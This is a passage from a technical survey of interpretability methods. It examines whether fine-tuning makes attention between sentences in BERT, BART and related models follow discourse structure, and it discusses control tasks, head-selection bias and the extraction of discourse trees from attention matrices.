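Without pretraining, a model learns a lot from the task data for MNLI but nothing useful from the data for QNLI. The same comparison works for attention. A link that appears only in the bottom row needs both pretraining and fine-tuning, so calling it "learned during fine-tuning" would be misleading.

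### Moving the sentences

Shuffling the sentences of a test text separates the effects of position and content. If the tokens of "no" still attend to Cat's question after it has moved three places up, the head is probably responding to the question's content. If they attend to whichever sentence is now two places back, the head isn't responding to that content. In a decoder, only orders that keep the question before the reply are informative, because the mask prevents the reply from attending to anything after it. Several shuffles are better than one, since a single shuffle may leave the question close to where it was.

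But in shuffled text, pronouns lose their referents and answers precede their questions, so a weaker match may only mean that the model handles unusual text poorly. Moving one unrelated remark between the question and the reply disrupts the text less and tests much the same thing. Models trained on the ordering task also have an advantage over the pretrained model on shuffled dialogues because these are their normal input, and this advantage has nothing to do with discourse links.

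### Control tasks for classifiers

Some studies train a classifier, or probe, to predict a link between two sentences from the attention weights of many heads. A good score may reflect what the probe has learned from its training examples rather than what the model encodes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking for this with a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word occurs, and trained the probe to predict these labels. Since the labels have no linguistic meaning, the probe can only memorise them. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

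They probed ELMo, a language model that predates BERT. When the task was to name each word's part of speech, two probes looked equally good until the control task separated them:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

Predicting grammatical links is closer to the sentence-level case. Its control task randomly assigned each word a link to itself, to the first word or to the last word. The probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 on the real links and 93.0 on the random ones.

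*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a weakness in them. Its probe, which works by prompting the model, reached 74.48% on a control task. That score would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, which contradicted the paper's other results. The paper suggests that the model's representations may help even when the labels are random. Pretraining helps the representations identify words clearly, which makes it easier to memorise one label per word.

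Unlike words, most sentences occur only once, so the random labels have to depend on something that recurs, such as a sentence's opening word.

### Choosing one head out of 192

BART's encoder has 192 heads, 16 in each of its 12 layers. If none of them were related to discourse, and their scores on a set of texts were independent noise around the same mean, the best head would still score about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean on average. If the noise had a standard deviation of 1 point, choosing the best head would therefore add about 2.7 points to the result. With the 1,920 heads of the model in *Thought Anchors*, it would add about 3.4 points.

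Heads are not independent, which reduces this figure. If every pair of heads has a correlation of ρ, the expected lead is 2.7 × √(1 − ρ), or 1.9 standard deviations for ρ = 0.5 and 0.9 for ρ = 0.9. If the heads instead form 48 independent groups of four identical copies, the expected lead is the same as for 48 independent heads, or 2.2. Real correlations are less regular than in either case, so simulating the selection is safer than relying on a formula.

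One way to estimate how well the best head would score by luck is to give each text the annotated links of another text with the same number of sentences, score all the heads, record the best score, and repeat this 1,000 times. Swapping links between whole texts preserves the typical distances between linked sentences, so a head that attends only to the previous sentence gains nothing over this baseline. Testing each head separately at the usual 5% threshold, without correction, would give about ten false discoveries among 192 heads that do not track the links.

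Percentiles can mislead in the same way. Kovaleva and colleagues looked for heads that link a verb or similar word to its participants, and singled out two of BERT's 144 heads whose scores exceeded the 99th percentile over all heads. But one or two of the 144 heads will always score above that percentile, because it is calculated from the same heads. The researchers call their result "limited evidence".

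To estimate how good a head is, one has to choose it on one set of texts and score it on another. Li and colleagues did this for the model trained to order game dialogues. Heads chosen on 50 dialogues scored 59.3 on the test set, close to the 59.5 of the best head chosen on the test set itself. Heads chosen on only 10 dialogues averaged 57.1, barely above the attach-to-previous baseline, with a standard deviation over ten runs of 2.6 points, compared with 0.7 for 50 dialogues. Huber and Carenini instead report the head that scored best on the test documents. Their random model had the same advantage, but the position rule had no heads to choose from, so BERT's 4.9-point lead over that rule is probably somewhat inflated.

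### Reliability

Correlating the heads' scores on two random halves of the texts shows whether differences between heads are stable. If the correlation r is 0.6, the split-half reliability of the scores on all the texts is 2r/(1 + r) = 0.75. A head that leads by 2.7 standard deviations should lead by about 0.75 × 2.7 = 2.0 on a new set of texts of the same size.

A reliable score isn't necessarily meaningful, since a head that always attends to the first token is perfectly reliable. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, ranked the heads of a model that processes images and text by their attention to the relevant part of an image. Two random halves of the data agreed on 96 to 99 of the top 100 heads. But when they changed which tokens' attention they measured, for example from the last token of the prompt to the tokens of the question, a median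 of only 49 heads stayed in the top 100. Repeating the ranking with a different pooling rule or different querying tokens is therefore worthwhile for sentence matrices.

Kadir and Sonntag also show why a single random set of heads is a poor baseline. They compared how well the selected heads and random heads from the same layers could steer the model's answers. Single random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84. With R random sets, the p-value also can't be lower than 1/(R + 1). For 20 sets the minimum is 0.048, and correcting for the study's 12 settings would raise it to 0.57. For 250 sets, the corrected minimum is 0.048.

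### Texts, seeds and effect sizes

The unit of statistical analysis should be the text. Li and colleagues tested on 109 dialogues of about 50 tokens each, which contain about 270,000 token pairs in total. Pairs from the same dialogue share speakers, words and a topic, so they are not independent. Even if the correlation between two pairs from one dialogue is only 0.05, treating all pairs as independent makes the standard error about 11 times too small. Researchers should compute one number per dialogue and compare dialogues, or resample whole dialogues to get a confidence interval.

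No text should be split between the training and test sets, either. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) probed the internal states of two language models prompted to reason step by step. Because the states within one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated, Mehrafarin and Konstas split the data by question, so that no probe was tested on a chain used to train it.

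Claims about the effect of training also need several training runs, because a different random seed changes the order of the examples and the starting values of the output layer. When Li and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning with three seeds, the trees from the model trained on game dialogues had an average branching of 1.27, with a standard deviation of 0.076 across seeds. Training on everyday dialogues gave 1.32, and the difference of 0.05 is smaller than that standard deviation.

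Runs that start from the same pretrained weights can be compared head by head. This doesn't work for models that differ in their pretraining seed, because the same function may appear under a different head number in each model. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) repeated its analysis on nine versions of the small model Pythia-14M, at 154 checkpoints each, to see whether heads that help resolve ambiguous words arise at similar times or places.

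With enough texts, even a rise in attention from 0.050 to 0.051 becomes statistically significant. A study should therefore report the size of the change, along with the change in the control model and the variation across seeds.

### The controls together

| Comparison | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Position-only rule or average position profile | The head favours early or neighbouring sentences whatever they say |
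| Randomly initialised model | The architecture and input words produce the pattern without learning |
| Same model before fine-tuning | Pretraining had already produced the pattern |
| Model fine-tuned on another task | Any further training would produce it |
| Model fine-tuned on shuffled labels | Exposure to the same texts is enough |
| Test texts with sentences moved | Attention follows places in the text, not content |
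| Control task | The probe learned the links itself |
| Separate texts for choosing and scoring heads | The best of many heads was lucky |
| Several training seeds | One training run was unusual |

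## How does attention between sentences change during fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning nearly always changes a model's attention maps because it adjusts the weights that produce them. It is harder to establish whether the change matches the relations that the task requires. Most studies compare the fine-tuned model only with its pretrained version, and several rely on inspecting a few texts.

### How much each layer changes

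Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of BERT separately on seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Six of these tasks present a pair of sentences and ask, for example, whether they mean the same thing. For each head and text, the researchers flattened the attention matrix into one long vector, once for the pretrained model (a) and once for the fine-tuned model (b), and computed the cosine similarity:

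cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

The similarity score is 1 if the two attention maps are identical and falls as they diverge. The researchers averaged it over up to 1,000 texts per task. In six of the seven tasks, the last two of BERT's 12 layers changed most. The exception was QQP, in which the model judges whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates.

Fine-tuning also raised the scores by 35.9 points on average, and Kovaleva and colleagues conclude that the last two layers encode task-specific features responsible for this gain. I don't think the comparison supports that much. The pretrained model's score on MNLI was about what guessing gives with three possible answers, presumably because its output layer had no training. So part of the gain may come from the output layer and have nothing to do with attention. Training the output layer alone, with the rest of BERT frozen, would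 show how much. (Whether a model can learn a task with its attention frozen is a matter for a later section.)

Changes also accumulate with depth. A head computes its queries and keys from the output of the layer below, so its attention can shift even if its own matrices stay the same. Attention in the last layers could therefore change most even if training had altered every layer's weights equally. One could test this by feeding the pretrained model's layer-10 output into the fine-tuned layer 11. Any difference from the pretrained attention would then come from layer 11's own weights.

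The cosine has a further weakness for sentence-level work: the largest entries dominate it, and these are often attention sinks. Consider one row of a sentence-attention matrix with a separate column for the sink:

| | Sink | Sentence A | Sentence B | Cosine with pretrained row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Preference reversed | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Sink halved | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.78 |

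Reversing the head's preference between the two sentences barely affects the cosine similarity. Halving the attention to the sink lowers it a lot, although B still gets three times as much attention as A. The gap is smaller with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the rows as probability distributions, but the divergence is still about three times as large for the change in the sink as for the reversal. It is safer to report changes in attention to the sink separately from changes in preference between the sentences.

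*DeformAr* (2025) uses the same per-head cosine for a BERT model fine-tuned to recognise names in text, and describes fine-tuning as aligning attention with task-specific structure. But the cosine only measures how much an attention map changed. It would fall just as much if fine-tuning had made the map less aligned with that structure.

A large change doesn't make a head important, either. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads one at a time by replacing their attention weights with uniform ones. The models for RTE (whether one sentence follows from the other) and STS-B (how similar two sentences are) both relied on the same two heads, in layers 2 and 4, far below the layers that changed most. In attention maps for a set of random inputs, both heads gave high weights to words that appear in both sentences. These heads do link the sentences, but only by matching words. Word overlap is a useful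 cue for entailment, but "Thomas sold william clay" and "william sold Thomas clay" contain the same words and neither follows from the other.

### What happens to the delimiters

Kovaleva and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning teaches BERT which kinds of words matter for a task. If it does, some attention maps should develop vertical stripes, which are columns of high attention to those words from all the other tokens. They checked nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects and negations, but found almost all the stripes on the start token and the separator. In every task, earlier layers attended more to the start token and later layers more to the separator.

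After fine-tuning, some heads changed in the expected direction, attending more to nouns and direct objects in the paraphrase and entailment tasks and more to negations in QNLI, the question-answering task. But the weights on these words were negligible compared with those on the delimiters. The paper attributes the stripes to pretraining.

*75 Languages, 1 Model* (2019) reports instead that BERT attended to punctuation much less after being fine-tuned to mark the grammatical links within sentences. The evidence is a visual check of the attention heads, illustrated with one head on one English sentence, so the result may not hold in general. If it does, the tasks could explain why the results differ, since a grammatical parser has to produce an output for every word, whereas the GLUE models produce one answer for the whole input.

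The separators can also change their role. In *Pretrained Language Models for Sequential Sentence Classification*, Cohan, Beltagy and colleagues (2019) used SciBERT, a BERT model pretrained on scientific text, to label each sentence of a scientific abstract as background, objective, method, result or other. They gave the model the whole abstract at once, with a separator after each sentence, and the model predicted each sentence's label from the vector of the separator that follows it.

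Before fine-tuning, the attention patterns of the separators and full stops were almost identical from sentence to sentence. Afterwards they differed, which Cohan and colleagues think probably reflects the sentences' different roles. This makes sense, because fine-tuning trains each separator to collect the information that determines one sentence's label. Dropping the separators before pooling is reasonable for many BERT models, but here it would remove the rows used to predict the labels. It would be better to count each separator as part of the sentence it labels.

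The paper also shows attention between the words of one abstract, in the top two layers. Before fine-tuning, the attention had no clear pattern. Afterwards, most sentences attended mainly to themselves, but the second and third attended to each other. The third sentence is hard to label alone but clearly describes a method when read after the second, so this pattern looks like the structure the task requires.

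Position alone doesn't explain the link, since other neighbouring sentences did not merge in this way. Shared vocabulary might, because both sentences contain "oracle", "provides" and "transitions". The figure also shows the maximum over 12 heads, so it can combine pieces from different heads into a block that no single head has. The figure covers only one abstract, which the researchers used to illustrate a case where context helps.

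Cohan and colleagues examined 134 sentences that their model labelled correctly and a rival model got wrong, and found that 34 of them needed context. A larger test could measure how often each of these 34 attends most to the sentence that resolves its label, and compare this with sentences that need no context.

The accuracy scores are better evidence that the cross-sentence connections help. The joint model scored 83.1 on the computer-science abstracts, while a model that encoded each sentence separately and then related them in an extra Transformer layer scored 78.8. The joint model also scored higher on two biomedical datasets. The models differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much cross-sentence attention helps.

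### Which tokens can affect the answer

A BERT classifier normally uses only the start token's final vector, so in layer 12, the last layer, only the start token's row of attention weights affects the answer. For a 50-token input, the other 98% of the rows in that layer's attention maps have no effect. They still change during fine-tuning because all tokens share the same query and key matrices.

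This makes the most striking numbers on attention between sentences harder to interpret. In *What BERT Based Language Models Learn in Spoken Transcripts*, Kumar, Sundararaman and Vepa (2021) studied two versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. One had been trained further on written chat and the other on transcripts of speech, including call-centre conversations. Both had learned only to predict hidden words. They then trained both models on next-sentence prediction, using utterances instead of passages.

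They measured how much of all attention went from one utterance to another. They also measured whether attention connected a customer's details with the agent's request. If the agent asks for a date of birth and a last name, the tokens of "ninth march ninety four" should attend most to "date of birth". The results were:

| Model | Attention between utterances | Details linked to the right request |
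|---|---|---|
| Chat version | 3.78% | 7.98% |
| Chat version, after next-sentence training | 41.98% | 38.62% |
| Transcript version | 3.65% | 10.19% |
| Transcript version, after next-sentence training | 46.27% | 42.64% |

The increase is very large. Before the training, Kumar and colleagues suspected that the models linked details so poorly because they hardly attended across utterances, and that training that rewards such attention would improve the links. The links did improve in both models, though neither had been trained on linking. The transcript version is also a partial control. It had already been trained on many call transcripts, so exposure to this kind of text was not enough to produce the effect.

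But 46% is not a sign of selective attention, because a head that spread its attention evenly would give a similar figure. If two utterances have m and n tokens, the share of such a head's attention that crosses between them is 2mn/(m + n)², ignoring special tokens. That is 50% for utterances of equal length and 38% if one is three times as long as the other. So the training raised attention between utterances from almost none to about the level of an even spread.

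The accuracy on details is more informative, although the paper gives no baseline for it. In the paper's example, the request has 11 words and the reply has 10. If a token in the date attended to one of these 21 words at random, it would land on "date of birth" 14% of the time, or 27% if it attended only to words in the request. If the example is typical, much of the improvement could come from attending to the right utterance, and the rest from attending to the right words within it.

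Kumar and colleagues found that attention between utterances rose during fine-tuning, especially in the final layer, and take this as a sign that next-sentence prediction needs such attention. If their model's decision is computed from the start token, as in BERT, the other tokens' attention in the final layer can't affect it, though changes one layer earlier could. They report no control task, so we don't know whether fine-tuning on another task with pairs of utterances would have the same effect.

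Two studies examine attention from the start token. In *Pretrained Transformers for Simple Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs*, Lukovnikov, Fischer and Lehmann (2020) fine-tuned BERT to find the entity in a question and the relation it asks about. Before fine-tuning, the start token attended mainly to punctuation. Afterwards, it attended to words that express the relation, such as "wrote" in "Who wrote Gulliver's travels?". This fits the task, because the model predicts the relation from the start token. But the researchers inspected only a few questions by hand and averaged attention across all 144 heads.

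*Attention Flows* (DeRose, Wang and Berger, 2020) presents a visualisation tool that traces attention backwards from the start token in the last layer. The tool links two tokens in neighbouring layers if any head's weight between them exceeds a threshold, then repeats this for each token it reaches. The model fine-tuned on QNLI linked "what year" in a question to "1950s" in the sentence that answered it, while the pretrained model mostly did not attend to the answer. This is close to the kind of link we are looking for. Because the tool follows paths through several layers, it can also find indirect connections that a single attention matrix would not show.

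The examples are again hand-picked, and DeRose and colleagues acknowledge that their tool does little to help choose representative ones. Any of the 12 heads in each layer can supply a link, so the number of possible paths also grows quickly. Counting the paths to the answer over many texts, and comparing that count with the one for equally distant words that aren't the answer, would show whether the pattern is common.

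### Stating the prediction first

Zhao and Bethard (2020), in *How does BERT's attention change when you fine-tune?*, provide a better method, although they studied relations within sentences. A negation has a cue, such as "not", and a scope, the part of the sentence whose meaning the cue reverses. They hypothesized that tokens in the scope attend to the cue. They then compared models fine-tuned on tasks that require knowledge of negation with models fine-tuned on control tasks.

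According to the review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), several heads already matched the hypothesis before fine-tuning and beat a rule that picks the word at a fixed distance. After fine-tuning on negation scope, the average head became more sensitive to it in every model variant. But Zhao and Bethard found that only the base models improved relative to the control task, so the large models' increased sensitivity is not evidence that they learned negation scope from fine-tuning.

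The large models may still have learned something about negation. Averaging over all heads dilutes the effect of any heads that specialize in negation, especially in a large model, which has more heads. If six heads each gained 0.24 in sensitivity, the average would rise by 0.010 across BERT-base's 144 heads but by less than 0.004 across BERT-large's 384. The large models may also have encoded negation outside the attention weights.

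The same design would work for sentences. For Cohan and colleagues' task, one could predict that the separator of an ambiguous sentence will attend more to the sentence that resolves its label than to other sentences at the same distance. The control would be a model trained on the same abstracts with shuffled labels.

A prediction can also use several real tasks as controls for one another. Jang, Byun and Shin (2024), in *A Study on How Attention Scores in the BERT Model are Aware*, predicted that syntactic tasks would increase attention to function words, such as "the" and "of", and that semantic tasks would increase attention to content words. For each word, they found the other word that received most of its attention and recorded its category. Their scores for function words in BERT's last layer were:

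| Task | Pretrained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| MRPC (are the sentences paraphrases?) | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow?) | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| SST (is the sentiment positive?) | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| QQP (are the questions duplicates?) | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| WiC (does a word keep its meaning?) | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Jang and colleagues report that this confirms their hypothesis. The direction of the change differs between tasks, so fine-tuning in general can't explain it. But the predictions were flexible. Both MRPC and QQP involve judging whether two texts mean the same thing, yet Jang and colleagues treat MRPC as syntactic and QQP as semantic, and they describe MNLI as needing both kinds of information.

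Three of the four low scores in the table rose and both high scores fell, so a drift towards the middle would be a simpler explanation for every task except WiC. The pretrained scores vary so much because each task has its own test texts. Running all six fine-tuned models on the same texts would remove this difference in starting scores.

Zaitova, Hirak and colleagues (2025), in *Attention on Multiword Expressions*, fine-tuned BERT-type models in six languages on two syntactic and two semantic tasks. They then used common texts to measure attention to idioms and to grammatically irregular phrases such as "all the same". Both kinds of task produced sharper peaks of attention than pretraining alone, so the sharpening isn't specific to either. Semantic tasks increased attention to these expressions in the higher layers in every language except Russian, where attention mostly fell. A study of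 only one language would have missed this difference.

The studies differ in how much they can establish:

| Study | Basis | Prediction stated first | Comparison with other training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kovaleva and colleagues | Up to 1,000 texts per task | For the stripes, and it failed | Seven tasks, each on its own texts |
| *75 Languages, 1 Model* | Visual check of heads | No | No |
| Cohan and colleagues | A few attention maps | No | No |
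| Kumar and colleagues | Averages over dialogues | Yes | No control task |
| Lukovnikov and colleagues | A few questions | No | No |
| DeRose and colleagues | Selected examples | No | No |
| Zhao and Bethard | Measurements over heads | Yes | Control tasks |
| Jang and colleagues | Six test sets | Yes, but flexible | Six tasks, each on its own texts |
| Zaitova and colleagues | Idioms and irregular phrases | Only in broad terms | Four tasks on common texts |

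### Instruction tuning

Current language models usually go through instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of requests and good responses. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues (not the work on position bias) which found that instruction tuning adjusts attention heads to capture relations relevant to the instruction. We would expect this kind of change if the training taught task-specific structure, but "instruction" covers many tasks, so a sentence-level test needs a narrower prediction. For example, the sentences of a response might attend more to a sentence in the request that sets a constraint, such as a word limit, than to an equally long sentence that doesn't.

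The kind of instruction tuning also affects where a model attends. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) compares standard instruction tuning with CINGS, an instruction-tuning method that trains the model to ground its responses in accompanying context. In the paper's attention maps, the CINGS models attend more to the input context, while the standard models attend more to the tokens they have already generated.

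Response length could distort a comparison of attention before and after fine-tuning. With a 200-token context, attention spread evenly across all tokens gives the response 20% of the weight after 50 generated tokens and 50% after 200. A model that writes longer answers would therefore seem to rely more on its own text. Feeding the same response through both models avoids this problem.

The choice of test text can also hide the effect of training. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared Google's Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version. The two models had similar activations at corresponding depths on web text, but their later layers differed on instructions. The paper measured activations, not attention weights, but the same could easily happen with attention, so researchers who test only on web text might wrongly conclude that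 instruction tuning changed nothing.

The paper offers two explanations for the late-layer difference. Later layers may perform the functions that instruction tuning targets, or the developers may have trained only those layers. In the second case, the location of the change would reflect the training procedure rather than where the model handles instructions. For the same reason, anyone comparing base models with the reasoning models built from them needs to know which layers the developers trained before interpreting where attention changed.

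## Does task training make attention follow discourse structure?

Linguists have drawn discourse trees by hand for hundreds of texts, so researchers can compare attention with these trees instead of relying on a few examples. They turn a head's attention into a tree, count how many of its links match the linguists' tree, and repeat the count after training the model on a task.

### Discourse trees and treebanks

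A discourse tree describes how the parts of a text build on one another. For written text, most researchers use Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST). The leaves of an RST tree are elementary discourse units (EDUs), and each step up the tree joins neighbouring spans into a larger one. Often one of the joined spans is more important (the nucleus) and the other supports it (the satellite). In Xiao and colleagues' example, a news report on an earthquake off Indonesia, the third unit describes the quake, the fourth names the source, and the fifth gives the location. Units 3 and 4 form a span that is the nucleus to the span containing unit 5.

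Such a tree is a constituency tree, because it groups units into spans. A dependency tree links every unit except the root to one parent. Researchers can convert a constituency tree into a dependency tree by attaching the main unit of each satellite to the main unit of its nucleus. For dialogue, annotators usually draw dependency links directly, and a unit can have several parents if it responds to several earlier units.

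A treebank is a collection of texts with such annotations. Four of them matter here:

| Treebank | Texts | Number of texts | Average units per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RST-DT | Wall Street Journal articles | 385 | 57 |
| Instruction-DT | Home-repair instructions | 176 | 33 |
| GUM | Many genres, from interviews to academic papers | 127, later 168 | 107 (in the first 127) |
| STAC | Chat from an online trading game | 1,161 | 11 |

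STAC is the source of the dialogue between Cat, Thomas and william.

### How to read a tree off an attention matrix

Suppose Cat answers the two refusals with "ok", and a head has the following mean attention weights between the four units. The numbers are made up, and we only allow links to earlier units.

| Querying unit | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: "none here" | 0.30 | | |
| 3: "no" | 0.25 | 0.15 | |
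| 4: "ok" | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

We treat each cell as the strength of a possible link and look for the tree with the largest total strength. If every unit takes its strongest link, units 2 and 3 attach to the question (unit 1) and unit 4 attaches to unit 2, for a total of 0.75. But if we draw these links as arcs above the text, the arc from 4 to 2 crosses the arc from 3 to 1.

The Eisner algorithm searches only trees without crossings, which linguists call projective. It finds the best structure for each pair of neighbours and combines these into the best structures for longer stretches, without listing every possible tree. Here it attaches unit 4 to unit 3 instead, for a total of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the attach-to-previous tree.

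The Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm allows links to cross. It starts from each unit's strongest link and repairs any loops. This example can't have any loops, so the algorithm would keep the tree with a total of 0.75.

If the annotator linked both replies to the question and "ok" to william's "no", the Eisner tree has all three parents right and the attach-to-previous tree has two right. The percentage of units with the right parent is the *unlabelled attachment score*, which we call the dependency score below.

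Constituency trees need a different algorithm, CKY, which also works from short spans to long ones. For each span from unit i to unit j, it tries every point k where the span could split in two. In the version used in the studies below, the score is

P(i, j) = max over k of ½ [P(i, k) + P(k+1, j) + c(k)]

Here c(k) is the mean attention from the left part to the right part plus the mean attention in the other direction. For a single unit, P is the total attention that it receives. With the weights above, the three ways to split the whole dialogue score as follows:

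| Split | Left part | Right part | c(k) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 2–4 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| 1–2 / 3–4 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 1–3 / 4 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

The algorithm therefore separates the question from everything after it, then separates unit 2 from units 3 and 4. This tree depends a lot on the halving. Because a unit's own score has less weight the deeper the unit is in the tree, the formula tends to put units that receive a lot of attention near the top. In a decoder, where early units receive the most attention, that would favour trees that split off one unit at a time from the left.

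All these algorithms return a tree for any matrix, even a random one, so only a tree's agreement with the annotation is evidence of structure.

### Summarizers trained on news

In *Predicting Discourse Trees from Transformer-based Neural Summarizers*, Xiao, Huber and Carenini (2021) asked whether a model learns discourse structure by learning to summarize. This is plausible because a summary should keep the nuclei and drop the satellites. They used a pretrained BERT to encode each EDU as a single vector and added a small Transformer of two or six layers on top to relate the EDUs to one another. They then trained the system to select the EDUs that belong in a summary.

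This design has two advantages. The upper Transformer computes attention between whole units, so the researchers didn't have to pool attention weights across tokens. Its layers also start from random parameters, so pretraining can't have taught them where to attend, although BERT's vectors may already contain useful information about each unit.

Attention averaged over the heads of a layer gave mixed results. In the smallest model trained on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the first layer had a dependency score of 23.7 on RST-DT with the Eisner algorithm and the second layer had 4.8, compared with 11.2 for random matrices. For constituency trees, the best layer average in any model was 63.2, compared with 58.6 for random matrices. These constituency scores look high because the measure also counts single units as spans, which always match and give every tree about 50 points.

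Single heads did much better. In the six-layer model trained on the same news articles, one head in the second layer scored 34.5 on GUM with the Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm, while the layer's average was 13.1. Xiao and colleagues trained this model from five random starting points, and each time one head clearly beat the others, though not always in the same place.

They also scored the heads at several points during training. As the summarizer improved, the best head's score rose and the match with discourse structure became more concentrated in that head. This is good evidence that the training produced the match, because the comparison follows the network from its untrained state. It doesn't show that summarization in particular was necessary, since another task on the same articles might have had a similar effect.

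The more serious problem is that the paper compares its trees only with those from random matrices. The best head scores 34.5 on GUM, while attaching every unit to the previous one scores 41.7 on a later version of the corpus. Xiao and colleagues do check whether their trees are trivial, and find that 40% of the head's links on GUM connect neighbouring units, against 53% in the human trees. They conclude that the head has learned more than position.

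But a head can produce many distant links that are mostly wrong. Of the head's correct links on GUM, 78% connect neighbours. Together with its score of 34.5, these figures imply that about 67% of its links between neighbours are right, but only about 13% of its distant ones. In texts of 107 units, 13% is still far better than chance. So the summarizer did learn something about distant relations, but its best head recovers the whole tree less accurately than a rule that doesn't use the text.

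### Fine-tuning BERT and BART

In *Towards Understanding Large-Scale Discourse Structures in Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Huber and Carenini apply the same tree algorithms to published versions of BERT and BART, whose attention was pretrained. The fine-tuned versions of BERT were trained to classify the sentiment of reviews (IMDB, Yelp and SST-2) or judge whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). Those of BART were trained to summarize news (CNN-DM and XSUM) or answer questions (SQuAD).

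| Model | RST-DT dependency | RST-DT constituency | GUM dependency | GUM constituency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, random weights | 13.3 | 25.5 | 12.4 | 23.2 |
| BERT, pretrained | 45.3 | 35.7 | 45.2 | 33.0 |
| + IMDB | 42.8 | 35.4 | 43.3 | 33.0 |
| + Yelp | 42.3 | 34.7 | 43.7 | 32.6 |
| + SST-2 | 42.9 | 35.5 | 43.5 | 32.6 |
| + MNLI | 41.8 | 34.8 | 43.3 | 32.4 |
| BART, random weights | 12.5 | 25.3 | 12.2 | 23.2 |
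| BART, pretrained | 41.7 | 39.1 | 41.8 | 31.8 |
| + CNN-DM | 44.3 | 40.9 | 42.8 | 32.7 |
| + XSUM | 41.9 | 40.1 | 39.9 | 32.1 |
| + SQuAD | 43.2 | 40.1 | 40.7 | 31.3 |
| Attach-to-previous / right-branching | 40.4 | 9.3 | 41.7 | 9.4 |
| Supervised parser | 71.2 | 72.0 | 56.7 | 58.6 |

The constituency scores here use a stricter measure that doesn't give credit for single units. A right-branching tree, which splits off the first unit at each step, is the constituency counterpart of attach-to-previous. The supervised parser, from 2017, was trained on human-annotated trees from the same treebank. Later parsers do better. *Can we obtain significant success in RST discourse parsing* (2024) reports that a fine-tuned Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters beat the previous best by about 3 points on RST-DT and 7 on GUM.

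Each BERT and BART score comes from the head that scored best on the test documents. This selection bias raises all the scores, but it probably affects the comparison between pretrained and fine-tuned versions less than the scores themselves.

The paper also reports that BERT and BART do much better than the summarizers of Xiao and colleagues, which it lists with dependency scores of 20.5 and 15.7 on RST-DT. But those scores match the earlier paper's layer averages rather than its best heads, so comparing them with BERT's best head exaggerates the advantage of pretraining. On GUM, a fairer comparison is about 45 for pretrained models and 34.5 for summarizers, although the tree algorithm and treebank version also differ.

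Pretraining matters more than fine-tuning in this table. It raises BERT's dependency score on RST-DT by 32 points over random weights, while each of the four fine-tuning tasks lowers it by at most 3.5 points. Fine-tuning changes the constituency scores by at most 1.8 points on either treebank. The constituency scores are also better evidence that pretrained attention contains discourse structure, because the best heads of BERT and BART score far above both the right-branching tree and the random network.

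The opposite results for BERT and BART are hard to interpret because the models were fine-tuned on different tasks. Huber and Carenini suggest that BERT's shorter input limit may have prevented it from learning long-range relations during fine-tuning. The difference in tasks may also explain the results, since judging a short review's sentiment requires less understanding of document structure than summarizing an article does. Fine-tuning both models on the same tasks could separate the two explanations.

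BART's gain of 2.6 points after training on CNN-DM is the best evidence in this study that training on a task can improve the match between attention and discourse structure. The first of three reasons for caution is sampling error. The RST-DT test set has only 38 articles, or about 2,150 units at the average length, so a score near 44 would have a standard error of about one point if all units were independent. They aren't independent, so the error is larger, but comparing two models on the same articles reduces the error of their difference.

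The typical head also didn't improve. BART's median dependency score on RST-DT was 15.8 before fine-tuning and 15.2 after fine-tuning on CNN-DM. Only the top scores improved, which could mean either that a head specialised or that the highest of many scores rose by chance.

The last reason is that a head's score could rise because it attaches more units to their predecessors, without learning anything new about which units belong together. Huber and Carenini compared the extracted trees with simple ones and found that the dependency trees mostly resembled the attach-to-previous tree, most closely after training on CNN-DM. News articles put the most important facts first, so a summarizer can learn a lot from position alone.

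The constituency trees are harder to explain this way. They overlap very little with right-branching or left-branching trees and resemble those of supervised parsers. The supervised parsers missed more than 20% of the spans that the attention trees got right, so attention captures some structure that those parsers don't.

### Putting dialogues in order

The ordering task of Li and colleagues has a more direct connection to discourse. Besides shuffling three utterances, they used three other schemes:

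- swapping the parts of a minimal pair, i.e. two speech turns from different speakers;
- dividing the dialogue into two to five blocks and shuffling the blocks;
- grouping everything that each speaker says, so that the model has to interleave the speakers again.

The final training set mixed all four schemes evenly. One version of BART learned to order everyday conversations from the DailyDialog collection, and another learned to order game dialogues from STAC. The researchers used the Eisner algorithm to extract a tree from each of the 192 encoder heads.

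To choose a head without labelled data, they introduced a score called Dependency Attention Support (DAS). For a dialogue of n units, it is the average attention weight on the n − 1 links in the extracted tree:

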